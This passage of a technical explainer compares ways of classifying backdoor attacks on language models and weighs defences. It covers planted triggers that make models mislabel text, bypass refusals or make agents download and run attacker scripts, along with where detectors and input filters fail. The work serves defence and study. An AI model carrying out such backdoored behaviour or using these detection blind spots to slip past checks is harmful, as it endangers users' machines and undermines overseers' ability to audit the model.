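# Classifying backdoor attacks on large language models: how the surveys of 2023–2026 differ, and which classification helps a defender

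## What is a backdoor in a language model, and what about it can be classified?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule that makes the model, or the system built around it, behave as an attacker chose whenever a particular signal is present, and normally the rest of the time. The signal is called the trigger, and the behaviour it causes is called the payload. Some authors call a backdoor a "trojan", as does *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers. Nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code, so a rule hidden in them can't be found by looking for a suspicious line.

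A common small example is a sentiment classifier, a model that labels a film review "positive" or "negative". Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, built one that answers "positive" whenever the token "cf" appears. (A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model reads as one unit.) For a test sentence that calls a film lifeless, the model gave a 0.10% probability of "positive" without "cf" and 100% with "cf" inserted in the middle. The trigger is "cf" and the payload is the label "positive".

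Kurita and colleagues chose a rare token, "cf", because a common word such as "the" would activate the backdoor in unrelated reviews, where somebody would notice, and later training would probably overwrite the association. The token has since become a stock example. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly credits it to BadNets, an earlier attack on image classifiers, possibly because Kurita and colleagues' tables name a comparison method "BadNet".

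A backdoor differs from an ordinary mistake because somebody put it there. It also differs from an adversarial example, which is an input crafted to fool a finished model that nobody has tampered with. All three can look alike from the outside. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms from plain misclassification were a problem throughout their detection programme, and that models also pick up "natural" trojans by learning bad shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass.

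### The training objective

To plant such a rule through training, the attacker needs the model to learn two things at once. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Overview of Backdoor Attacks in Large Language Models*, and Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the aim in nearly the same form:

θ* = arg min over θ of [ Σ ℓ(f(x; θ), y) + Σ ℓ(f(x′ ⊕ τ; θ), t) ]

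Here θ is the model's weights, f(x; θ) is the answer the model gives to input x with those weights, and y is the correct answer. The loss ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model's answer gets further from the wanted one; for a classifier, it is typically the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the wanted answer. The first sum runs over clean examples, and the second over the examples x′ that the attacker has poisoned. The trigger is τ, ⊕ means inserting it into the text, and t is the attacker's target, in this case "positive". The notation "arg min" means that θ* is the set of weights that makes the total as small as possible.

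If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.1% on the triggered review of the lifeless film, the loss on that example is about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. At 99%, the loss falls to 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so the model learns to associate "cf" with "positive". The first sum keeps the backdoor hidden, because worse predictions on ordinary reviews would raise the total loss.

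The formula doesn't specify who does the minimising. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) distinguish two cases in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies bad examples, and the victim unknowingly carries out the attacker's optimisation by training on them. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training and hands over a finished model.

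Kurita and colleagues used model poisoning. Their victim downloads the weights and then fine-tunes them (trains them further) on their own data. The attacker therefore wants a low loss on triggered inputs after this fine-tuning, which the attacker doesn't control. When the attacker prepared the weights by simple training on poisoned IMDb film reviews, without seeing the victim's data, only 14.5% of triggered negative reviews were classified as positive after the victim's fine-tuning. A method that discouraged conflict between the attacker's training and the victim's raised this to 99.8%. With Yelp or Amazon reviews instead of IMDb, the simple method also worked, reaching 100%.

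### Two measurements

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the payload. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Suppose a tester has 1,000 reviews, half of them negative, and the model labels 920 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 92%. The tester then inserts "cf" into the 500 negative reviews, and the model calls 490 of them positive, so the attack success rate is 98%. The tester leaves the positive reviews out of the second test because "positive" is already the correct label for them.

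Both figures need to be compared with those of an untouched model. In Kurita and colleagues' experiment, the untouched model had an accuracy of 92.9% and, through ordinary error, called 4.2% of the triggered negative reviews positive. One of the poisoned models had an accuracy of 92.3% and called 100% of those reviews positive. A buyer who checked only the accuracy would have seen a difference of 0.6 percentage points.

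When a model writes text or takes actions, the success rate also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in agents, systems in which a language model issues commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent download and run an attacker's script. They count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the malicious command, reasoning that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is a reasonable measure of danger, but it can give a much higher rate than testing each prompt once. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, the 32-attempt rate would be about 81%. Their best result, 92.7%, is therefore not directly comparable with Kurita and colleagues' 100%.

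### The stages of a model's life, and who supplies what

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it. Each handover between them gives an attacker a chance to interfere.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer gathers an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, and trains the model to predict the next token. Strangers wrote that text, and no one can check all of it. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy some of the domains and replace the pages. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that just 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of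 600 million to 13 billion parameters (a parameter is one weight), while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The payload was denial of service, which in effect makes the model useless on demand. Hu and colleagues used a more elaborate payload and got their best results by poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, though the attack still had some success at 0.0005%.

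The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to imitate good answers that people have written to sample requests. It is usually called instruction tuning when the requests are instructions covering many kinds of task. The datasets are far smaller than the pre-training corpus and may come from staff, contractors or public repositories. Companies that adapt someone else's model also start at this stage. They download the weights and use their own examples to train either all the weights or a small added set called an adapter.

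Preference and reinforcement training comes next. People compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Some developers train on the comparisons directly, or reward answers that a computer can check. The suppliers at this step are the people who compare the answers. Reese and colleagues describe an attack in which false preference labels plant a trigger that, when added to any prompt, gets past the model's refusals. The attack required about 5% of the preference data to be mislabelled in models of up to 13 billion parameters, a much larger share than the pre-training attacks needed.

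Along with the weights, the developer ships a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and often a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the single text that the model reads. Anyone who repackages the model can alter these files, so the rule can be in the software even if the weights are unchanged. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) is about backdoors of this kind. The definition above includes "the system built around it" to cover them.

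The last stage is inference, when the model is used. The builder of an application writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, and may add a few worked examples of the task. The user types a query. In many products, a search component also adds third-party documents. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses in these applications to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. An attacker can exploit this without any training. Reese and colleagues cite BadChain, an attack that inserts a false reasoning step into some of the worked examples in a prompt. When the trigger appears in the query, the model repeats the false step and arrives at the attacker's answer. On GPT-4, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on average.

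### Planting and activation

Zhou and colleagues divide every backdoor attack into injection and activation. Activation can come long after injection. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Privacy of LLMs* that attackers typically inject backdoors during pre-training or fine-tuning, whereas activation happens at inference. An attacker needs some control over the training data or the model to inject a backdoor, but may need only the ability to send a query to activate it.

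Sometimes the victim activates the backdoor, and the attacker need not be present. Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a string of odd punctuation marks that never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to place it where the agent will read it, for instance on a web page. The other was any folder path containing the word "anthropic", which an employee of that company might type during a normal day.

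Their measurements also show a third moment, when the backdoor starts to work. The poison went in during pre-training, but the success rate was still low when pre-training ended because the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which the agent would work. Clean supervised fine-tuning taught it that format. With the folder-path trigger, the largest model then reached a success rate of 92.0%, followed by 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Someone who tested only the pre-trained model would have thought the poisoning had failed, and someone who found the backdoor after fine-tuning might have blamed the fine-tuning data, which were clean. In BadChain, by contrast, planting and activation can happen within a single prompt.

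### One attack, several answers

Any of these attacks can be classified by at least five properties: when the backdoor entered, how the weights changed, what the attacker altered, what triggers the backdoor, and what it is for. The third property is the compromised component, meaning whatever the attacker changed and the defender received. It may be training data, weights or an adapter, text in the model's context, or software such as the tokenizer. Natanzi and Tang (2026) argue in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the word "poisoning" is insufficient without saying what was poisoned, because the object may be pre-training data, a collection of documents for retrieval, a stored memory or something else.

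The compromised component is easy to confuse with the stage. Kurita and colleagues tampered with a pre-trained model and Hu and colleagues with pre-training text, so "pre-training" describes both, but the victim receives model weights in the first case and web pages in the second. Which component counts as compromised also depends on the defender. A developer who trained on Hu and colleagues' poisoned corpus could search it, while a customer who downloaded the finished agent would have only the weights.

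*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) describes an attack similar to "cf" that also changes some answers while leaving the others almost unaffected. The target is again a sentiment classifier and the payload is again "positive", triggered when a review mentions "James Bond: No Time to Die". The attacker only adds examples to the training set and does not edit the weights directly. Fifty examples that did not contain the trigger phrase gave a success rate of 49%, and accuracy on other reviews fell from 94.8% to 94.7% at worst.

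| Attack | When it entered | How the weights changed | Compromised component | Trigger | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues | Before the victim's fine-tuning | Attacker trained them, then victim did | Weights | Rare token | A false "positive" |
| *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* | During the classifier's training | Victim trained them | Training data | Film title | A false "positive" |
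| Hu and colleagues | Pre-training | Developer trained them from scratch | Training data | Odd punctuation or a folder path | Control of the user's machine |
| BadChain | Inference | Not at all | Worked examples in the prompt | Phrase in the query | A wrong answer |

The answers partly constrain each other. An attack that leaves the weights alone cannot have entered during pre-training, and one that works through an adapter almost always belongs to fine-tuning. Beyond such limits, one answer reveals little about the others. Even the payload does not determine the purpose. Kurita and colleagues used the same five rare tokens to make bad reviews look good and to get toxic posts and spam past separate filters. In Hu and colleagues' attack, the model learns one fixed command, but the attacker can rewrite the script behind it at any time after release, so the attacker may not have decided what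 harm to cause when planting the backdoor.

Some frameworks describe each attack along several dimensions. Fendley and colleagues separately specify the poisoned examples, the trigger, the resulting behaviour and the manner of deployment. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) merges the attacker's capability and the affected stage into one set of four categories. Most surveys still need a main set of headings, so they pick an axis, the single property by which they divide attacks into categories.

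Surveys commonly classify backdoor attacks in four ways. Zhao and colleagues sort them first by fine-tuning method, meaning whether the attack updates all the model's weights, a small added set or none. Zhou and colleagues sort first by the pipeline stage at which the backdoor enters, and Yang and colleagues by the kind of text that carries the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues, whose taxonomy covers many attacks besides backdoors, sort first by the attacker's goal.

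## What does each kind of defence need before it can work?

A classification helps a defender if an attack's category indicates which defences could stop it, and that depends on what each defence requires. Some defences require access to the model's weights or training data, but a company that rents a model over the internet may see only its answers. Each defence also relies on some regularity in how backdoors behave, and an attacker who knows the defence can try to build a backdoor without that regularity.

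Defences fall into six families. Training-data screening takes place before or during training. Weight inspection and weight repair apply to a finished model. Context screening, input filtering and output monitoring operate while the model is in use.

### Training-data screening

To screen training data for backdoors, the defender must have the data and control the training that follows. A simple screen for a sentiment classifier counts how often each word occurs with each label. Suppose half the reviews in a dataset are labelled "positive", and "cf" appears in 100 reviews, 99 of them positive. By chance, about 50 would be positive, with a standard deviation of 5, so the count is almost ten standard deviations too high. The defender removes those reviews and trains on the rest. The same test would flag "masterpiece", because people use that word in positive reviews. Someone has to decide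 which associations are legitimate, which is easy for "cf" but harder for the name of a film or a company.

The count works only if the poisoned examples contain the trigger. The fifty examples in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* never mentioned the James Bond film that served as the trigger, so counting mentions of its title would have revealed nothing.

Training text for a generative model has no labels to count, so a defender may ask another language model to judge each document. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports that such judges can work well when the unwanted behaviour is obvious from the documents, but that the task is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. It gives the example of distillation, in which a student model trains on another model's answers and can pick up an unwanted trait even after somebody removes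 the answers that obviously display it. The paper's own method, GradDiff, identified a poisoned trait in a controlled test. Reese and colleagues, however, cite a case in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to cause harmful behaviour, and simple anomaly detection failed to stop it.

Pre-training corpora are also hard to screen because they are so large. In a corpus of a billion documents, a screen that wrongly flagged one document in a thousand would produce about a million false alarms, while only 250 documents might be poisoned.

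A developer can also try to contain the poison during training without finding it. Antipov (2026) describes one way to do this in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, a Russian news article on three new defences. The method adds several specialised blocks to the model and directs the malicious behaviour into one of them. Before release, the developer disconnects that block by setting one control parameter to zero. The researchers tested this on four model families, three types of attack and two types of task. In most tests the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0 and 10%, with little change in ordinary answers. A customer who receives a model somebody else trained cannot use this method.

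### Weight inspection

The teams in TrojAI, a US intelligence programme described by Reese and colleagues, settled on two approaches to detecting a backdoor in a finished model. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model.

To use trigger inversion on a sentiment classifier, a defender could collect 50 negative reviews and search for a short string that, when inserted, makes the model label nearly all of them positive. They would then repeat the search for the other label and, if they have any clean models, on those too. The model is suspect if the string for one label is much shorter or more effective than the comparisons would suggest. The defender needs some clean inputs, a short list of possible payloads and the ability to run the model a great many times, but doesn't need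 training data or knowledge of the trigger.

This search is far harder for models that write text. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000 one-token triggers, about a billion two-token triggers and roughly 3 × 10²² five-token triggers, and the payload can be any text. With images, a computer can speed up the search by adjusting each pixel slightly in whichever direction strengthens the effect, but a token can't be adjusted slightly. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, tested three methods that adapt this technique to text. None of them recovered the planted trigger, and they instead found generic strings that get past a model's refusals. Ranking candidate strings by how often each one produced the payload did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the defender must already know the payload and have a list of candidates that includes the trigger.

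BAIT, which won TrojAI's two language-model detection rounds, searches for the payload and ignores the trigger. If the payload is a fixed sentence, training on it makes each word strongly predict the next. Once the first word appears, the model tends to finish the sentence whatever the prompt. BAIT therefore appends each token of the vocabulary in turn to a set of ordinary prompts and follows the most probable continuations. If the average probability stays high along the whole sequence, BAIT reports a backdoor.

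Such detectors are usually scored by AUC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Reese and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98 for BAIT on 125 language models, against 0.61 for five search methods adapted for comparison. In one of the language-model rounds, four teams reached 1.00.

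That perfect score came under favourable conditions, because all the triggers and payloads in the round were fixed sequences of tokens and every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators ran the four winning detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst detector performed about as well as random guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, though, the median detector's score fell by less than 0.05 on weak backdoors.

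Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, shrink the search by exploiting the fact that models memorise some of their training text. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs only the model files and has four steps:

1. It gives the model nothing but the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned training examples, trigger included.
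2. It extracts the strings that recur across these outputs.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and ranks them by three signs of a trigger. The model processes the inserted piece almost separately from the prompt, its next words become more predictable, and its answer departs from the usual one.
4. It tries the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

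The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that had learned to output a fixed hostile sentence, and 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would also raise none about one time in 18. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it can be enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time.

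The last step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' method needs some measure of changed behaviour, so their claim that the method requires no knowledge of the payload is true only of the first three steps. They used one measure for repeated fixed answers and another for insecure code, and a different kind of payload would need its own measure. They acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation premise, though not the full scanner, on a model that reacts to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs related to the backdoor.

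The signs in the third step may also vary with the type of model. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that backdoored versions of BERT, an older model used mostly for classification, concentrate their attention on the trigger. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs some tokens more than others. This concentration appeared only when the trigger was in the input, so examining attention on clean text would not have exposed the backdoor.

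Weight analysis avoids the search and is fast, but Reese and colleagues found that it worked best on small models with a set of reference models for comparison, and much worse on large ones. It helps to have the base model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from. *Watch the Weights* (2025) looks for behaviours introduced by fine-tuning, using the fine-tuned model and its public base but none of the fine-tuning data. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare the two models neuron by neuron (a neuron is a single unit of the network) and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. Such comparisons assume that the base model is clean. If the backdoor entered during pre-training, both models contain it and comparing them may not reveal it.

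Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) did not use a reference model in *Lazare, veni foras*. They studied an attack that rewrites fewer than ten little-used neurons, and had AI agents build a detector for it. The detector flagged 91.4% of the altered models in the test set (32 of 35) and 9.7% of the clean ones (3 of 31). All the altered models came from variants of this one attack, and another 151 models, altered and clean, were set aside for training, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector would find an unfamiliar kind of backdoor. In a separate trial, an agent told where to look found all seven altered neurons in one model. Another agent, given a clean model, mistook a normal pattern of activity for tampering.

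A defender who correctly detects a backdoor may still not find its trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of techniques and concludes that some can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the defender already knows the payload and wants to find which situation triggers it. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

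### Weight repair

Repair requires the weights and permission to change them. One of the oldest methods, fine-pruning, comes from work on image classifiers. The defender runs clean examples through the model and records each neuron's average activity. They delete the least active neurons, a few at a time, until accuracy on clean examples starts to drop, and then fine-tune the remaining network on clean data to recover the lost accuracy. The defender does not need to know the trigger. The method relies on the backdoor being in neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs. It fails when the backdoor uses neurons that the model also needs for those inputs, because deleting them damages the model.

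*UOR* (2023), which presents an attack on pre-trained models, reports that the attack's triggers still controlled the model's answer after pruning, but led to different labels. A defender who tested only for the original wrong label could have concluded that the repair had worked.

BEEAR, a 2024 method for language models, alternates between two steps. First it holds the weights fixed and searches for a change to the model's activations (the numbers its neurons produce as it processes text) that causes unwanted behaviour on many different prompts. Then it holds that change fixed and trains the weights until the model behaves properly despite it. The idea is that different triggers push the activations in similar directions, so a model that resists the artificial change should also resist the real trigger. The defender needs examples of good and bad behaviour but not the trigger. Providing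 these examples is feasible for a payload such as answering harmful requests, but much less feasible for a false "positive", because the defender would have to guess which ordinary-looking answers are wrong.

Antipov describes two newer repairs. The first repair is for adapters. It finds the directions within the added weights that carry the backdoor's influence and removes them. This cut attack success from nearly 100% to below 10% without retraining the suspect weights. The second is for defenders who know neither the trigger nor the payload and have no clean copy of the model. They make several copies of the suspect model and plant a different backdoor in each. Components that change in all of these copies, but not in control copies, probably help to turn triggers into behaviour. The defenders suppress those components in the suspect model and briefly fine-tune it on ordinary tasks. This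 worked against backdoors that altered answers, caused unjustified refusals or produced dangerous code, but it depends on the unknown backdoor using the same components as the planted ones.

Reese and colleagues call completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem. Their programme's methods could reduce the threat, but a defender could not be certain that a repaired model was clean.

Steering is a reversible alternative that doesn't change the weights. While the model runs, the defender adds a fixed set of numbers to its activations to push them in a chosen direction. A natural choice is the direction used by a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected imminent bad behaviour in test models with an AUC above 0.99, even when researchers built the probes from general questions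 unrelated to the trigger.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors this way in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. The direction derived from six general questions, taken from Anthropic's work on probes, did no better than random directions. No single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction derived from the trigger worked better, but a real user wouldn't know the trigger. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

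*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German on a trigger, and found that the internal features that best detect the trigger do not necessarily control the switch. Removing some features elsewhere in the network did suppress it. A defender can therefore detect a trigger well and still not know where to intervene.

### Context screening

The defender must be able to read everything the application gives the model: the system prompt, the worked examples and any retrieved documents. They don't need access to the weights, so someone building an application on a rented model can do this, although the end user often can't.

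An attack like BadChain puts its false reasoning step in plain text among the worked examples, so a person, or a second model that sees one example at a time, can check whether each step follows from the question. Retrieved documents are harder to check, because the reviewer may not know the right answer. One option is for the model to answer the question once from each document, and for the software to return the most common answer. Suppose a search for the capital of Peru returns ten documents, two of them written by an attacker. The attacker controls at most two of the ten votes, so "Lima" still wins.

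This defence assumes that the attacker controls only a minority of the documents and that one document is enough to answer the question, so it does not suit questions that require combining several documents. It also needs ten runs of the model instead of one.

Screening the context helps little when the backdoor is in the model's weights, because the trigger can look harmless. One of the triggers that Hu and colleagues planted is a folder path containing "anthropic", which is harmless text to a model without the backdoor. An attack can also split its trigger. Reese and colleagues describe one that trains the model to react only when one phrase is in the system prompt and another is in the user's message, so checking each text separately would miss the combination.

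Microsoft's scanner has the reverse gap. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the scanner does not examine an agent's external memory or the state of the agent's surrounding software. A clean result for the weights therefore leaves the context unchecked.

### Input filtering

An input filter examines the user's query before the model answers. The best-known example is ONION, which Qi and colleagues published in 2021. It finds words that don't belong by using perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave each word. If every word had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50.

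*Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) sets out the procedure. ONION computes the perplexity p₀ of the whole input, removes the i-th word and computes the new perplexity pᵢ. The suspicion score of that word is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

A high score means the text is much more natural without the word. ONION deletes words that score above a threshold and passes on the rest.

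In the example sentence "the film cf is slow and lifeless", each ordinary word has an invented probability of 1 in 50, and "cf" has one of 1 in a million. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that removing a word doesn't change the probabilities of the others.

| Text | Perplexity | Score of the removed word |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 206 | – |
| Without "cf" | 50 | 156 |
| Without any one ordinary word | 260 | −55 |

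With a threshold of 100, ONION deletes only "cf". The defender needs just the query and a small language model for scoring, without access to the defended model's internals. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) used the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters.

The method needs a short input and a trigger that disrupts it. In a review of 230 words with the same invented probabilities, removing "cf" lowers the perplexity only from 52.2 to 50, a score of about 2. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) found this weakness in practice when ONION could not defend a classifier of full-length IMDb reviews. ONION is also slow on long texts because the scoring model has to run once for every word. Triggers made of natural language are another difficulty.

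ONION can also fail when a text contains more than one trigger. When *BadPre* (2021) inserted one trigger word, ONION removed it and accuracy returned to normal. With two trigger words side by side, ONION usually removed only one, and the other still worked. *UOR* reports a similar result and suggests that it may occur because perplexity stays high when one trigger is removed but others remain.

Other filters test how the model reacts. RAP, which *Expose Backdoors on the Way* also describes, adds a word that sharply lowers the model's confidence on clean inputs but has little effect on triggered ones. RAP needs more access than ONION because the defender must prepare this word for the particular model and see the model's output probabilities.

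Both approaches look for the trigger in what the user typed. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) instead puts it in the model's own earlier answers. ONION, RAP, translating the input into another language and back, and storing the weights at lower precision all did little to stop this attack. On Mistral and Gemma models, its success rate stayed at or near 100% under almost every defence. A filter applied to the whole conversation might do better, but it would have the same difficulty with long texts as ONION.

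### Output monitoring

The last chance to stop a backdoor comes after the trigger has worked, when the payload begins to appear. CleanGen, published in 2024, compares the suspect model with a second model during text generation. It assumes that a backdoored model gives the attacker's words a far higher probability than another model would.

Suppose an agent has met its trigger and is about to write a command that downloads a malicious script. Suppose also that the suspect model gives the command's first token a probability of 0.90 and the second model gives it 0.003. CleanGen divides the first number by the second and gets 300. For an ordinary word with probabilities of, say, 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio is 1.5. If the ratio exceeds a threshold such as 20, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the second model and lets the suspect model continue from there.

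CleanGen needs token probabilities from both the suspect model and a second model, and many rented models don't provide them. The second model can be weaker, and can even have a backdoor, as long as it isn't the same one. If both models were trained on the same poisoned web pages, both could give the malicious command a high probability, and the ratio between the two probabilities would be too low to flag it. A payload that any model might write, such as a slightly slanted opinion, would also pass. False alarms are likely if the suspect model has learned specialised vocabulary that the second model lacks, and CleanGen would replace correct words with worse ones.

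A defender with access to a model's activations can monitor them with a probe. Reese and colleagues report that the best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.998 when training had placed the payload immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the payload could come anywhere later. They trained these probes on labelled examples containing the trigger, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor wouldn't have.

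A simpler monitor for agents records their actions. Zeng and colleagues recommend logging commands, file changes and network calls, and keeping credentials and sensitive files out of an agent's reach unless it needs them. Neither measure requires access to the model's weights or a theory about the trigger, but the defender must be able to recognise a harmful action. A defender can spot an unexpected download in a log, but not a film review wrongly labelled "positive", because that label looks like any other.

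### The preconditions side by side

Backdoors in software such as the chat template don't fit neatly into these families. A monitor may catch their payloads, but comparing the files with the developer's originals is a more direct check. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanning as the first line of defence against malicious code that runs when somebody loads a model. A malware scan could miss a template that quietly adds an instruction to the conversation, because the template may contain no such code.

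| Family | What the defender must hold | What it assumes about the attack | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data screening | Training data and control of training | Poisoned examples look unusual, alone or in aggregate | Examples omit the trigger, or the signal is spread thinly |
| Weight inspection | Usually the model files; for some methods a clean base model or examples of the attack | The trigger or payload is fixed, the model has memorised the poison, or the weights show an anomaly | Variable triggers, unreliable backdoors, very large models, a base model with the same backdoor |
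| Weight repair | Weights, permission to change them and usually clean examples; for BEEAR, also examples of bad behaviour | The backdoor is separable from normal abilities, or resembles backdoors the defender can simulate | The backdoor shares neurons with normal work, or the defender can't recognise the payload |
| Context screening | System prompt, worked examples and retrieved documents | The malicious text is recognisable, or the attacker controls a minority of the documents | The rule is in the weights, or the trigger is split between texts |
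| Input filtering | The query; for ONION, also a small scoring model | The trigger is in the query and disrupts it | Long inputs, fluent or multiple triggers, a trigger outside the query |
| Output monitoring | Outputs or a log of actions; for CleanGen, also token probabilities and a second model without the same backdoor | The payload is visibly harmful, or improbable to another model | The payload looks like an ordinary answer, or both models share the backdoor |

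## What does sorting by fine-tuning method tell a defender?

Zhao and colleagues divide backdoor attacks into three categories by what happens to the model's weights. Full-parameter fine-tuning can change every weight, while parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes only a small set, usually new weights added alongside the frozen originals. Attacks without fine-tuning leave the weights unchanged and mostly work through the text the model reads, as BadChain does with its false reasoning step.

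The survey classifies attacks by fine-tuning method because the method affects how much computing power the attacker needs. Training every weight of a large model takes expensive hardware, and larger models need more of it, so the survey describes attacks as shifting towards the two cheaper categories. It particularly calls for more research on attacks without fine-tuning, which need neither the hardware nor permission to alter the weights or the training data.

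### How low-rank adaptation works

The best-known parameter-efficient method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. LoRA freezes a matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product changes W's effect:

W′ = W + AB

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. At a rank of 8, A has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and B has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 65,536 values, about 0.4% as many as W. The product AB is the same size as W, so every entry of W′ can differ from W, but each row of changes must be a weighted sum of the eight rows of B.

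A and B make up the adapter. Its owner can share it as a separate file, or add AB to W and share the result as an ordinary model. An adapter for Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full model (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*).

Two other parameter-efficient methods, prompt-tuning and P-tuning, train a few artificial tokens that the model reads along with the user's text.

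### Attacks that are hard to place

Many attacks involve two rounds of training, one by the attacker and one by the victim, and a defender can't tell from the category which round it describes. Under low-rank adaptation, Zhao and colleagues discuss an attacker who trains a malicious adapter and shares it. A defender who downloaded that adapter can delete it and return to the original model. Under the same heading, they discuss a backdoor that an attacker plants by full-parameter fine-tuning and that survives when the victim trains an adapter on clean data. Deleting the victim's adapter would not remove this backdoor, because it is in the underlying model.

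Pre-training isn't fine-tuning, so this classification has no category for pre-training poisoning. Full-parameter fine-tuning is the nearest match, because both update every weight. The fine-tuning method reflects the attacker's computing cost only when the attacker does the training. In data poisoning, including Hu and colleagues' attack on pre-training, the victim pays for the training.

Instruction tuning is also hard to place. Zhao and colleagues classify it as a parameter-efficient method, alongside LoRA and prompt-tuning, but the term describes what the training examples contain. A developer can do instruction tuning by updating every weight or by training an adapter. If somebody has poisoned the instructions, the developer has the same dataset to screen either way. Conversely, BadEdit appears under full-parameter fine-tuning, although it directly edits only a small number of weights.

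Merged adapters blur the line between parameter-efficient attacks and attacks without fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues trained an adapter that contained only a backdoor, then combined it with a harmless adapter for solving mathematics problems:

W′ = W + (A₁ + A₂)(B₁ + B₂)

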